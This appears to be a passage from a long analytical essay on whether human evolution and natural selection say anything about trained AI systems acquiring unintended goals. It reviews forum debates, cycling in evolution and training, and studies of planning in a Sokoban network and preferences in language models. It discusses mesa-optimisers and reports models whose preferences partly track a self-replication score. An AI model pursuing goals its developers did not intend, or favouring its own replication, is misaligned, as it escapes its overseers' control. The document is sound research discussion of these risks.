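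Cannell adds that if intelligence usually led species to abandon reproduction, we might expect to find traces of them, such as the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs that died out. He acknowledges that we couldn't have observed our own species failing in this way, because we wouldn't be here. That doesn't explain why we find no ruins from other species, but there may be none because no other species developed the technology to build cities. We would then have only one case of a technological species, and no idea how typical it is.

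Commenters under the post disagreed with his choice of objective. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the total number of copies goes up. One commenter imagined a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, while every copy of it makes all members reproduce slightly less. The gene spreads through the whole species, even if the species then dies out. A gene with the opposite effects disappears, although it would have made the species more numerous. Yudkowsky makes the same basic point in an essay on the site Read the Sequences, where he says that natural selection concerns gene frequencies, not the good of groups or species.

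Cannell replied that species and local populations also compete, so a gene that ruins its population may disappear along with it. The commenter answered that nearly all the power of selection comes from competition between genes within a population. They also suspected Cannell of choosing the objective after seeing the result. If we define a search's objective as whatever it produced, no search can ever produce the wrong thing.

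The commenters are right about what selection favours. The gene in their example spreads because its carriers do better than their rivals, even though everyone ends up worse off, as with defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The size of the human population therefore doesn't measure how well people do what selection favours.

Cannell could still be right about results, which matter more to AI developers. Human reproduction shows that a mixture of partly relevant desires can produce a great deal of something without anyone aiming at it directly. But the human population grew so much partly because technology kept more children alive while many people were still having large families, so its growth is only weak evidence about what happens once people can easily satisfy their desires without having children. One commenter puts the world fertility rate at 2.3 children per woman, above the 2.1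 often quoted for a stable population. At these rates, each generation would be about 10% larger than the last, but many developed countries are already below 2.1.

Natural selection might also make families larger again. Cannell notes that some people consciously want many descendants, and that genes that encourage this would spread if the rest of the population stopped having children. Another commenter doubts that this would happen fast enough, because culture now changes much faster than gene frequencies.

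Developers can retrain an AI system that turns out to have the wrong goals, as selection can slowly change a species that has too few children. This works only if the developers notice the problem while they can still act on it, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they will. Human history can't settle whether that doubt is justified, because no species has ever been able to prevent its own genes from changing.

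### Is fitness a target at all?

The argument starts from the premise that selection favoured human ancestors with higher inclusive fitness. Sotala thinks this shorthand is misleading, because fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not what gets selected.

He illustrates this with a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. In a population of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. The breeder chooses by eye and breeds from all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third. The light variant's share of all copies of the gene rises from 60% to 67.5% in the next generation. If every chosen moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, each original light copy leaves 45 copies on average and each dark one leaves 32.5.

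We can call 45 and 32.5 the fitnesses of the two variants. The breeder wanted light moths, and the fitnesses measure how strongly the breeder's choices favoured the light variant. If the breeder had wanted dark moths, the dark variant would have had the higher fitness. Whatever a breeder selects has high fitness by definition, so it would be strange to say that the breeder was trying to maximise the moths' fitness.

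Sotala argues that natural selection is similar, except that what it favours keeps changing. Peppered moths in England were mostly light until soot blackened some industrial cities and dark moths became harder for birds to see. When pollution fell, light moths became the majority again.

His strongest examples involve frequency dependence, where the population itself causes the change. Bushes that evolve trunks shade their neighbours and spread, but once every plant is a tree, they all produce less fruit than the bushes did. Bacteria can go through a cycle like that of the *E. coli* strains, in which selection favours making a toxin and its antidote, then dropping the toxin, then dropping the antidote, and then making the toxin again.

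Engineers who train a system to classify pictures, by contrast, reward correct classification from start to finish. Sotala therefore thinks the right comparison is with a specific thing that selection favoured in people, such as caring for their children. Most people still care for their children, despite all their new abilities. He thinks the analogy is at most weak evidence that an AI system will keep the goals its developers trained it to have. He is cautious about this and says there are more direct arguments for worrying about AI.

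leogao replied that AI training can have changing conditions too, much as the commenter who brought up AlphaZero had argued. A tactic that earns rewards early in the training of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may stop working once its opponents learn to defend against it, but people would still say that AlphaGo was training to win.

leogao also denied that natural selection picks colours arbitrarily. Moths become darker when dark moths survive and reproduce better, and lighter when light moths do. In a breeding programme, the breeder decides on a colour first, and this determines which moths reproduce. In the wild, the surroundings determine which moths reproduce, and the colour follows from that. It is therefore reasonable to say that natural selection is closer to optimising for survival and reproduction than for any particular colour.

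Sotala answered that AlphaGo's reward always depends on winning, so training always pushes it towards positions in which it has won. The bacteria are different because selection favours making the toxin at one time and not at another. He compared this to rewarding AlphaGo for winning until it wins consistently, then rewarding it for losing.

leogao is right about the moths. Their colour changed when the trees changed, and "whatever helps moths survive and reproduce" predicts this better than any fixed preference for a colour could. But Sotala is right that this isn't a target in the sense that a won game of Go is. The rules of Go define a win independently of who is playing. What helps bacteria reproduce depends on what the other bacteria are doing, and their success changes the answer.

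The exchange also led Sotala to narrow his objection. He agreed that a goal created by some process will operate even where its results no longer serve the purpose it evolved for. He rejects only the stronger claim that human evolution gives us good reason to expect a catastrophic departure from what developers intended. leogao was defending the weaker claim, so they disagree less on this point than they first seem to.

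### What cycling does to the argument: the author's analysis

The theory of optimisation principles makes Sotala's objection more exact. If a model has an optimisation principle, its score lets us measure how far an organism's goals depart from what selection favours. In the example with a fixed number of nest sites, selection maximises the number of young per nest. If a bird could have raised three young but raised two because it liked spacious nests, its goal lowered its score by one. We could also use the score to tell whether a cleverer bird with the same goal did better or worse.

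Rock-paper-scissors has no such scale. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1, and consider two imaginary creatures. One always wants to play paper, while the other wants to beat whichever move is most common and can work out how. The table gives each creature's invasion fitness when it is rare.

| Resident population | Creature that wants to play paper | Creature that wants to beat the most common type |
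|---|---|---|
| All rock | +1 | +1 |
| All paper | 0 | +1 |
| All scissors | −1 | +1 |

A creature that wants to play paper has exactly the goal that selection favours among rock players and the opposite of the goal it favours among scissors players, even though the creature and its abilities are the same in both cases. Its goal has no general distance from the target, because no single score applies to all the populations.

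We can still use invasion fitness, *s*(*Y*|*X*), to check whether its goal suits the population it is in now, for any mutant *Y* and resident *X*. The goal of beating the most common type suits every population in the table, at least while creatures with that goal are rare. If they became common, they would have to beat each other, and some other goal might do better.

This local criterion is enough to support the weak conclusion, even if evolution never had a fixed target. Suppose that most people average 2.1 children and that a heritable, stronger desire for children raises the average to 2.5. If children simply copied one parent's desire, the share of people with the stronger desire would grow from 1% to half the population in about 26 generations, or roughly 650 years. These numbers are also invented, but if any such variant could spread, present human desires aren't the ones that selection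 favours in present conditions.

The strong conclusion loses more support. It predicts that the gap will show as capability grows, and humans are supposed to be an example. But in a population that cycles, a creature's fixed goal can repeatedly stop matching what selection favours and then match it again, without the creature gaining any new ability. A mismatch alone therefore doesn't show that greater capability has exposed a flaw. In human history, capability and surroundings changed together, each affecting the other, so it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch comes from either.

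Sotala made a related point in his reply to leogao. We would expect to see much the same modern human behaviour whether capable minds abandon what selection shaped them for or evolution never consistently favoured any single thing. If both explanations predict small families in rich countries equally well, small families are no reason to prefer one to the other.

Nobody has shown that human desires evolved in cycles, and lasting rock-paper-scissors cycles seem to be uncommon in the species biologists have studied. But the objection holds even without cycles, as long as there is no fixed score, and Metz and Geritz consider models with such a score exceedingly rare among realistic ones. However, they also found that some models have an approximate score that selection nearly always increases. If human evolution was like that for long periods, "raise children who survive" may have been close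 to a fixed target, and people would be a better precedent for training.

But most people still want to raise children. Evolved goals may therefore have lasted best where human evolution most resembles training on a fixed objective. This is only mildly reassuring, since people want a few children, not as many as possible, and Soares would say that such a partial match isn't good enough for AI.

A fixed objective doesn't guarantee the right goal either. The reward in the maze never changes, yet a door-seeker and a red-seeker get the same reward. Developers do often write down a fixed training objective, so a gap between objective and goal also makes more sense for a trained system than for an evolved one. The strong conclusion could therefore be true of AI even though human evolution provides little evidence for it. Establishing it would require evidence about training.

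- *Trained systems have learned objectives.* Hubinger and colleagues say that the conditions which produce internal optimisers are very poorly understood.
- *Training favours unintended goals.* It would have to do so by enough to make the intended goal unlikely, which doesn't follow from the number of possible goals.
- *Developers can't correct the mismatch in time.* Natural selection can't inspect an organism's desires or anticipate a change in its surroundings. Developers can at least try to do both.
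- *The mismatch matters.* A system with slightly wrong goals might still be safe in most of the situations it meets, or it might behave like the sweet tooth that led to sucralose.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the behaviour of recent AI models, which is more direct evidence about these premises than human evolution is. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the argument at an earlier step, because he thinks training differs too much from natural selection for one to be a guide to the other.

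## Is training a network like natural selection?

Training a network is like natural selection in some respects. Under certain simplifying assumptions, both follow the same gradient in small steps. But natural selection changes genes, which build brains that then learn on their own, while training changes the network directly and uses much more detailed feedback. Evolution can also cycle through the same states, and so can training if the network's success depends on something else that is learning at the same time.

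### What changes and what lasts

| | Natural selection | A person's learning | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each gene variant is | The connections in one brain | The network's parameters |
| Feedback | How many offspring each organism leaves | Rewards and errors throughout life | A slope for every parameter at every step |
| What lasts | Genes | Only what other people pick up | All the parameters |

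Gradient descent calculates how to change every parameter at once, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help. In a network with a million parameters, a random change typically moves the network about a thousandth as far in the best direction as a gradient step of the same size, and half of random changes move it the wrong way. Natural selection partly compensates by acting on many organisms at once.

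People disagree about which process is more likely to produce a general-purpose internal search. Whether selection favours a mutation depends on its net effect over a whole lifetime of different situations, while a gradient step reflects only a batch of examples, which suggests that evolution favours general methods more strongly. But engineers average each step over a large batch, so changes that help with only a few examples tend to cancel out. Gradient descent also changes many parts of a network together, so it may be able to build a mechanism whose parts would be useless alone.

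### Genes that build learners

Pope argues that human evolution is a bad guide to AI because brains do most of their learning within a lifetime, and in most species that learning is lost when the animal dies. Natural selection then slightly changes the genes that build the next generation's brains. He assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes only one.

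Culture let people pass on part of what they had learned. Pope calculates that even if they passed on only one part in 10,000, culture would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* summarises him as claiming that this gain in efficiency fully explains the huge jump in human capabilities. Pope sees no similar gain available in AI training, where every step already builds on the parameters left by the previous one.

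To repeat what happened to humans, a developer would have to build an inner optimiser whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this, even to make a system more capable. He cites a method for training networks to learn new tasks quickly, which used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner loop.

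He also rejects the usual story about contraception, which treats people as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. Each person's brain learns afresh in the environment they are born into. A forager and a city-dweller are therefore more like two networks trained by the same method on different data.

This differs from the maze with red doors, where one trained system moves to a new maze. The human case is still relevant because developers often reuse a training method on new data, and human history suggests that a method that reliably produced one kind of behaviour may produce another when the data changes.

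Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress, since AI systems might contribute to AI research or gather new training data. He considers gathering data riskier, because he thinks a model's values depend much more on its training data than on its architecture. Still, he expects most alignment techniques to keep working after such advances, with ordinary engineering work to adapt them. He recommends testing this by combining existing alignment techniques with recent advances.

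### Replies to the two-level argument

One reply is that the lesson from evolution holds despite these differences. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, one character predicts that the first superintelligence's goals will likewise bear no resemblance to the loss function that produced it. Another, Simplicia, answers that experience contradicts this, because engineers train networks for very specific tasks and get networks that do them. That evidence is about the networks' behaviour rather than their goals. The two-level argument, however, counts only against the strong claim that training usually produces unintended goals, and is compatible with the weaker claim that it can.

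The comparison also depends on how much of their behaviour people learn. Replying to CuriousApe11's question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes wrote that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including its reward function. He added that another school, which includes Steven Pinker, gives learning a smaller role, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem closer to that view. A commenter on Pope's essay thinks genes plausibly encode even a high-level concept such as "snake". The more that genes fix directly, the more a person in a modern city resembles a trained system in an unfamiliar setting. The resemblance also holds for someone who grows up with little food and then moves to a city full of cheap sweets, because they take the same brain, and many of the same desires, into a new environment.

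Unlike Pope, Buckman thinks gradient descent is more like evolution than like learning. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, he points out that networks have separate phases for training and use, while human learning has no such division, and that developers need an internet's worth of text to train a broadly capable model. On this view, the closest counterpart to human learning might be what a trained model picks up from the text in its context window.

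That possibility has become more important with reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A commenter on Pope's essay suggested that very long chains come close to meeting all three of his conditions. The parameters stay fixed while the model works, as genes do during a life, and the model can try one approach, detect a mistake and switch to another. Training then adjusts the parameters based on the result.

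Another commenter saw two differences. Developers can base the reward on what the chain contains, whereas natural selection can't write what an organism saw into its offspring's genes. A model also doesn't start each chain from scratch, so it keeps whatever it has learned about human values. But the commenter expected developers to lose the ability to reward the contents, because models might reason better in something other than human language.

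Long reasoning seems to restore two levels, though without the extreme imbalance in Pope's account. Even if a chain had 30,000 steps and each were as good as a brain update, it would have 40,000 times fewer steps than his human generation has brain updates. However, if developers reward only the final answer, the feedback becomes almost as sparse as natural selection's, because the whole chain gets a single score. An agent that saved notes for later copies of itself would be even closer to the human case, because the notes would work like culture.

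### Breeding dogs instead

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares training to dog breeding. Breeders choose their animals' surroundings and which behaviour to favour, much as developers choose a model's data and rewards. Nobody bred dogs to maximise their descendants in every possible environment, so the post's measure of success is how well they get on with people. By that standard, most breeds have turned out well, and those that attack people unprompted were mostly bred for aggression.

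The post argues that training has two advantages over breeding. Developers don't have to wait for a lucky mutation, and a network can learn complicated concepts, such as human welfare, that a genome could hardly encode. Human learning shares these advantages, but developers can choose what to reward, whereas people can't choose what their brains find rewarding, and some people's brains reward cruelty. The post concedes that a model can understand a concept without caring about it, and that superintelligent dogs might replace their owners with better ones.

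Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competing AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they vary, differ in success and pass on their features. He expects selection to make them selfish and power-seeking. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions are only a minimum, and that a process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. Engineers can foresee some effects of a change, copy features between unrelated systems and redesign a system from scratch. They may also select for obedience, as farmers do with livestock. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, which they think could be a grave danger.

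Both versions of the breeding argument assume that people can recognise the trait they want. A breeder who sees a dog only in daylight can't tell whether it is also calm at night, and developers who test a network only in mazes with red doors have the same problem.

### When selection follows the gradient

Blind mutation and selection can follow the same slope as gradient descent. Suppose an organism's fitness rises by 3 for each unit of one continuous trait and by 1 for each unit of another. The organism produces an exact copy of itself and a mutant that differs by 0.01 in one trait, up or down at random. Only one of the two survives, and the mutant's chance of surviving is ½ plus five times its gain in fitness.

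A mutant with more of the first trait gains 0.03 and survives 65% of the time, while one with less survives 35% of the time. For the second trait, the chances are 55% and 45%. Averaged over the four possible mutants, the first trait rises by 0.00075 and the second by 0.00025. This three-to-one ratio matches the ratio of the slopes, although the process never calculated a slope. In general, the average step points exactly along the gradient under the following conditions.

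- The fitness function stays fixed, whatever other types are present.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers of fixed length.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are extremely small.
- Only one lineage survives at a time, as in the example.
- Organisms don't exchange genes.

The last two conditions can be relaxed. A large population still follows the gradient if each mutation takes over or disappears before the next one arises, or if genes mix throughout the population and the mutations are too small to affect each other's chances of spreading. If mutation favours some directions, the average step is biased towards them. The fixed fitness function is the most important condition here, because frequency-dependent selection violates it.

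Training and natural selection may take the same average step, but the noise around that step can differ. Engineers usually use *stochastic* gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a random batch of examples. If two parameters always matter together, every batch will move them together, whereas mutations that are equally likely in every direction would move them independently.

Biologists have a closely related equation for whole populations. If a trait has a bell-curve distribution, its average changes in one generation by its variance multiplied by the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness. With a variance of 0.01 and a slope of 2, the average rises by 0.02, the same amount that a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 would raise a parameter on that slope. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) therefore treats variance as evolution's learning rate. His model also lets the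 fitness function change at random between generations, as if each generation of birds were born in a different habitat. These changes play much the same role as fresh batches of training examples.

Grimmer follows a small part of an asexual population and works out how much its average must jump at random if the calculation is to match real evolution. For a single trait, the variance of the jumps is approximately

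μ² − (*V*′ − *V*),

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds each generation, and *V* and *V*′ are the group's variance before and after. If μ² is 0.0001 and the group's variance stays constant, the typical jump is 0.01. With this noise added, stochastic gradient descent and several more advanced methods become valid simulations of asexual evolution. The widely used Adam optimiser does not, unless one alters its momentum term, which carries part of earlier steps into later ones.

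Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, includes Adam in a broader formula:

Δ**θ** = **Mf** + **b** + **ξ**.

Here **f** is the slope of performance, **M** rescales the step, **b** covers momentum and similar effects, and **ξ** is noise. Grimmer objects that this formula can be used to classify an optimiser's parts but not to determine whether any evolving population could behave that way. The objection is fair, and Frank's formula is also so broad that it gives only weak support for inferring anything about AI from evolution. If natural selection, Newton's method and Bayesian updating all fit it, we learn little about what goals a process will produce from knowing that the process fits.

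Grimmer also shows how a population can differ from a single network. He imagines a maze whose corridors all have the same fitness and whose walls are fatal. A single network in a flat corridor has no slope to follow, but mutation gradually spreads a population along the corridors until part of it reaches the exit.

His results assume that fitness doesn't depend on how common other types are. They also don't resolve Pope's objection. The equations may describe both how selection changes genes and how training changes parameters, but genes build a learner, while parameters determine the model's behaviour directly.

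### Training on a fixed loss

Suppose training takes infinitely small steps, which mathematicians call gradient flow. The parameters **θ** then change at the rate d**θ**/d*t* = −∇*L*, and the loss changes at the rate

d*L*/d*t* = −|∇*L*|².

The right-hand side is negative unless the slope is zero, so the loss falls whenever the parameters move. Training therefore can't cycle, just as evolution can't cycle when it always increases a single fixed function of the traits.

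Finite steps can overshoot the minimum. With one parameter θ and a loss of θ², the slope is 2θ and the minimum is at zero. A step size of 0.1 takes θ from 1 to 0.8 and then 0.64, so it approaches zero. A step size of 1 takes it from 1 to −1 and back again forever, and a larger step size makes the swings grow.

Random batches also make some steps raise the loss. Near a minimum, the parameters keep jittering unless the steps shrink. With several parameters, the jitter can circulate in a preferred direction if its pattern doesn't line up with the shape of the loss. The noise keeps this movement going, and the loss doesn't favour each position in turn, as selection favours each strategy in rock-paper-scissors.

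### Two learners at once

Now suppose one learner adjusts *x* to lower *f* = *xy*, while another adjusts *y* to raise it. This is a miniature generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes fake data and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Here the real data are always 0, the generator always produces *x*, and the discriminator gives each number a suspicion score of *y* times that number. Real data always score 0 and fake data score *xy*, so the discriminator does better when *xy* is higher and the generator does better when it is lower.

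If *x* starts at 1 and *y* at 0, the discriminator raises *y*, because the fakes are positive. The generator lowers *x* in response. When *x* reaches 0, the fakes are perfect, but *y* is still positive, so the generator keeps lowering *x* below 0. The fakes are now negative, so the discriminator starts lowering *y*.

With infinitely small steps, *x*² + *y*² never changes, and the two learners go round a circle forever. With simultaneous steps of size η, the squared distance from the resting point at zero becomes

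(*x* − η*y*)² + (*y* + η*x*)² = (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²).

For η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% a step. After 100 steps, it has grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, so the distance has grown by about 64%. A full loop takes about 63 steps. With half the step size, the distance still grows, but more slowly, by about 28% over 200 steps.

Each learner correctly follows its own slope, but together they move away from the only resting point. The result also depends on when the engineers stop training, since *y* is about 1.1 after 16 steps and about −1.3 after 47.

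Engineers can prevent this in several ways. For example, each learner can take a trial step, calculate the slopes at the point they reach, and then apply those slopes from where it started. In this game, the squared distance then shrinks by about 1% a step. So whether the learners cycle depends on both the game and the training method.

A program that trains against itself can also cycle. For example, it might keep a probability for each move in rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly multiply each one by a factor that is larger the better the move does against the program's current mix of moves. With very small steps, the probabilities follow the replicator equation, so if a win adds as much to the score as a loss subtracts, the program cycles just as a population does. If it also trains against earlier versions of itself, it gains less by specialising in the move that beats the one it currently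 favours.

Many games combine skill with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose player A beats B by an average of 5 points, B beats C by 5, and A beats C by only 1. Ratings of 2, 0 and −2 predict margins of 2, 2 and 4. The actual margins differ from these by 3 points each, in favour of A against B, B against C, and C against A, which is the rock-paper-scissors part. Here A still beats both of the others, because these differences are too small to reverse the order given by the ratings. If they were 5 points each, C would beat A, and a program could keep beating its latest predecessor without getting better overall.

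### Preferences that go in circles

Developers often train language models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a single score. They then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores. In a common formula, the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(*r*_B − *r*_A)), where *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores.

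A single score can't represent preferences that go in a circle. Suppose a third of judges rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the data contain every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the reward model predicts 50% for each comparison.

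If the data contain only comparisons of A with B and B with C, the reward model fits odds of two to one for A over B and for B over C. It then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, although two thirds prefer C. Its scores are fixed, so training on them in small enough steps can't cycle, and it settles on A, which has the highest score.

Developers can instead reward an answer for beating the model's own current answers. With these judges, a win and a loss are equally far from an even split, so the model may circle between the three answers. Developers often also penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. In this example, a steady penalty of that kind makes the model spiral inward instead, as long as the steps are small enough.

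Retraining the reward model can cause cycles too. Suppose a reward model gives long answers higher scores, so the language model learns to ramble. The developers retrain the reward model to penalise length, and the language model's answers become too short. The next reward model then gives long answers higher scores again. This is the *xy* game, with *x* as excess length and *y* as the penalty for it. The swings should shrink if the developers keep the old comparisons in the data and the reward model can learn to score both extremes poorly.

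*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests that AI companies may alternate between two kinds of training. One rewards correct answers to checkable problems, and the other instils good character, which the first kind can damage. In an invented example, one kind pulls a parameter towards 1, the other pulls it towards −1, and each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance. If developers switch after every step, the parameter ends up moving between about −0.11 and 0.11. If they switch after every 20 steps, it moves between about −0.98 and 0.98, and the released model depends on which kind of training came last. The schedule drives this cycle from outside, as the weather may drive the lizards' cycle.

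These examples show how training could cycle, but not how often this happens in large models. To find out, developers could save versions of a model throughout training and compare each with all the others, much as Buskirk and colleagues did with yeast. Comparing each version only with the one before could miss a cycle.

If such a cycle did occur, we would lose the fixed scale that a fixed loss provides for measuring how far the model's goals are from what training favours. There is no such scale for a creature in a cycling population either.

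### When a moving target helps

Frequency dependence can also make adaptation faster. *Evolution is exponentially more powerful with frequency-dependent selection* (Kaznatcheev, 2020) builds on a model by Leslie Valiant that treats evolution as a restricted kind of machine learning. An organism's fitness depends on its overall performance across a range of challenges, and selection acts only on this overall result, not on how it does on each challenge. Valiant's model distinguishes environments that a population can adapt to in a feasible time from those it can't.

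An environment called Parity belongs to the second group. In an example with 20 switches, the right response depends on whether an odd or even number of switches in a secret subset are on. There are about a million possible subsets. If every setting of the switches is equally common, an organism that tracks the wrong subset is right exactly half the time, even if its subset is wrong by only one switch. Its overall success therefore provides no information about how to improve. A learning algorithm with access to individual examples can treat them as simultaneous equations and solve them, but selection in Valiant's model can't.

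Kaznatcheev adds other organisms to the model, so the mix of challenges depends partly on which types are present. A mutant and the residents then play an evolutionary game, and he proves that the population can adapt to Parity. Single mutations quickly take the population to one of a huge number of local fitness peaks. It then moves more slowly from peak to peak, each time by a double mutation followed by a single one, until it reaches the highest.

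The time this takes grows only as a power of the problem's size. Sixty switches have about 10¹⁸ possible subsets, for example, while 60 cubed is only 216,000. Short bursts of frequency dependence are enough, but the proof relies on the population being finite.

The proof covers one specially constructed environment, and frequency dependence was usually a hindrance in Svensson and Connallon's model of a changing environment. Still, the proof suggests why developers might accept some risk of cycling when they train a model against opponents or a changing grader. The opponent or grader changes which problems the model meets, and this may give the model a slope to follow where a fixed set of problems would give none.

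## Do trained networks turn out to be optimisers?

At least one trained network is an optimiser. It is a small network trained on a puzzle game that makes plans, and researchers have worked out much of how. The evidence about large language models is more mixed. Their choices often fit a single ranking of outcomes, but more detailed questioning reveals many exceptions, and the ranking seems to have little effect on how well the models perform. Some trained systems have also learned to pursue things their developers didn't intend, which can happen without any internal search.

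### When search pays

Hubinger and colleagues expected training to produce internal search only under certain conditions. Noughts and crosses doesn't require search, because a few rules are enough for perfect play. Chess and Go have so many positions that a player constantly meets new ones, and the best programs in 2019 used a hand-written search procedure.

A simple model explains why varied tasks favour search. Suppose training can supply *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the number of options that remain. The system will face *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. Training can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search procedure, which then supplies *x* bits of its own in whatever situation comes up. Training spreads the rest of its budget over all *N* situations, so each one gets

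(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

For example, let *P* be 1,000, and suppose building a search procedure that supplies 10 bits uses up 200 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, each gets 100 bits without search and 90 with it. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 bits without search and 18 with it. Search gives each situation more bits once there are more than 20 kinds. The model exaggerates the advantage of search if a rule learned in one situation also helps in others, as it often does.

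A small network is more likely to learn to search, because a general method for finding routes takes less space than memorising every turn in a long maze. But a network can also be too small to hold a search procedure at all. Memory also favours search, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to compute. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a penalty on computing time would favour ready-made rules instead.

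They also noticed that evolution favours compact designs, such as a general search procedure, because it shapes brains indirectly, through the genes that build them. Gradient descent lacks this pressure towards compactness.

### A network that plans its moves

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays the game well. The network meets two of the conditions above, since the levels vary and it has a memory. It also performs three rounds of computation before each move. But nobody gave it a planning procedure or a program for predicting the effects of its moves.

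The researchers used linear probes to look for plans. These are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto it, and from where. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had already computed something about its future moves.

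When the researchers drew the network's predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appeared first and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the predictions became more accurate.

A network might represent a plan without using it, so Bush and colleagues tested this by changing the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as used. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the network then took the long route to solve the puzzle. As a control, they made random changes of similar size.

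| Layer altered | Player's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network stores routes in grids called path channels, which have one number for each square of the board. Its connections extend a route a few squares at a time. A wall produces negative values, which travel back along the route and erase it. If two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this, both routes stayed active.

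Wiping the memory of the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by about 58%, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by about 11%. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers strengthened its route-extending connections by 40%.

The network's objective differs slightly from its training objective. In training, it lost 0.1 points for each move, but the values it assigns to routes don't depend on their length. It still tends to take the shorter route, because that route reaches the box first and suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the network take the longer route.

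They conclude that a mesa-optimiser which acts in an environment now exists. The network is strong evidence for the inner-search claim, since it builds several possible routes, compares them and acts on the winner. It fits the strict definition less well, because that definition requires an explicitly represented objective. The network represents the target squares, but its preference for short routes exists only as a side effect of timing.

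Within Sokoban, the goal is fairly stable. Bush and colleagues found that the network still planned when they added boxes and targets or made walls appear and disappear. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanism in four more networks that they trained separately. But we can't learn from a network that sees only Sokoban boards whether a goal would persist in a wider world. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

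### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Nobody has traced a large language model's decisions in comparable detail, so most researchers test the as-if claim instead. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing each pair from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers then looked for a utility function, a set of scores that would explain the choices.

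They treated each outcome's score as slightly random, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ turns its input into a probability using the bell curve. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and each has a variance of ½, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. If another outcome has an average of 2 and the same variance, the model should choose it over *y* 98% of the time.

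Such scores explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The researchers also checked how often preferences among three outcomes were circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Random preferences would be circular a quarter of the time, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. Linear probes could also predict the scores from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the models represent something like a ranking. This isn't evidence that they search for ways to achieve the highest-ranked outcomes.

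Some of the preferences were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's choices implying that it valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues also tested for something like inclusive fitness. They scored each outcome by how much it would help an AI system replicate, multiplied by how similar the copies would be to that system. The models' preferences agreed moderately with this score, but the researchers call the result preliminary, and a model could give such answers without ever trying to copy itself.

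Some critics object to forcing models to choose. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 language models could also answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked directly about their preferences, they gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Answering "it depends" may only be a cautious habit from training, but a forced choice can make a model look more decisive than it is.

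Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when the options change slightly. Suppose a model would rather have a river clean enough to swim in than a new library. It should then also choose a river clean enough to drink from over the library. If it chooses the library instead, its preferences are circular.

Researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison with a statement if it never chose a more desirable version over that statement less often than a less desirable one. On average, models passed about 60% of the time, even though they put two versions of the same outcome in the right order 97% of the time. They did best on outcomes about life and species, and much worse on those about personal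 freedom and religion.

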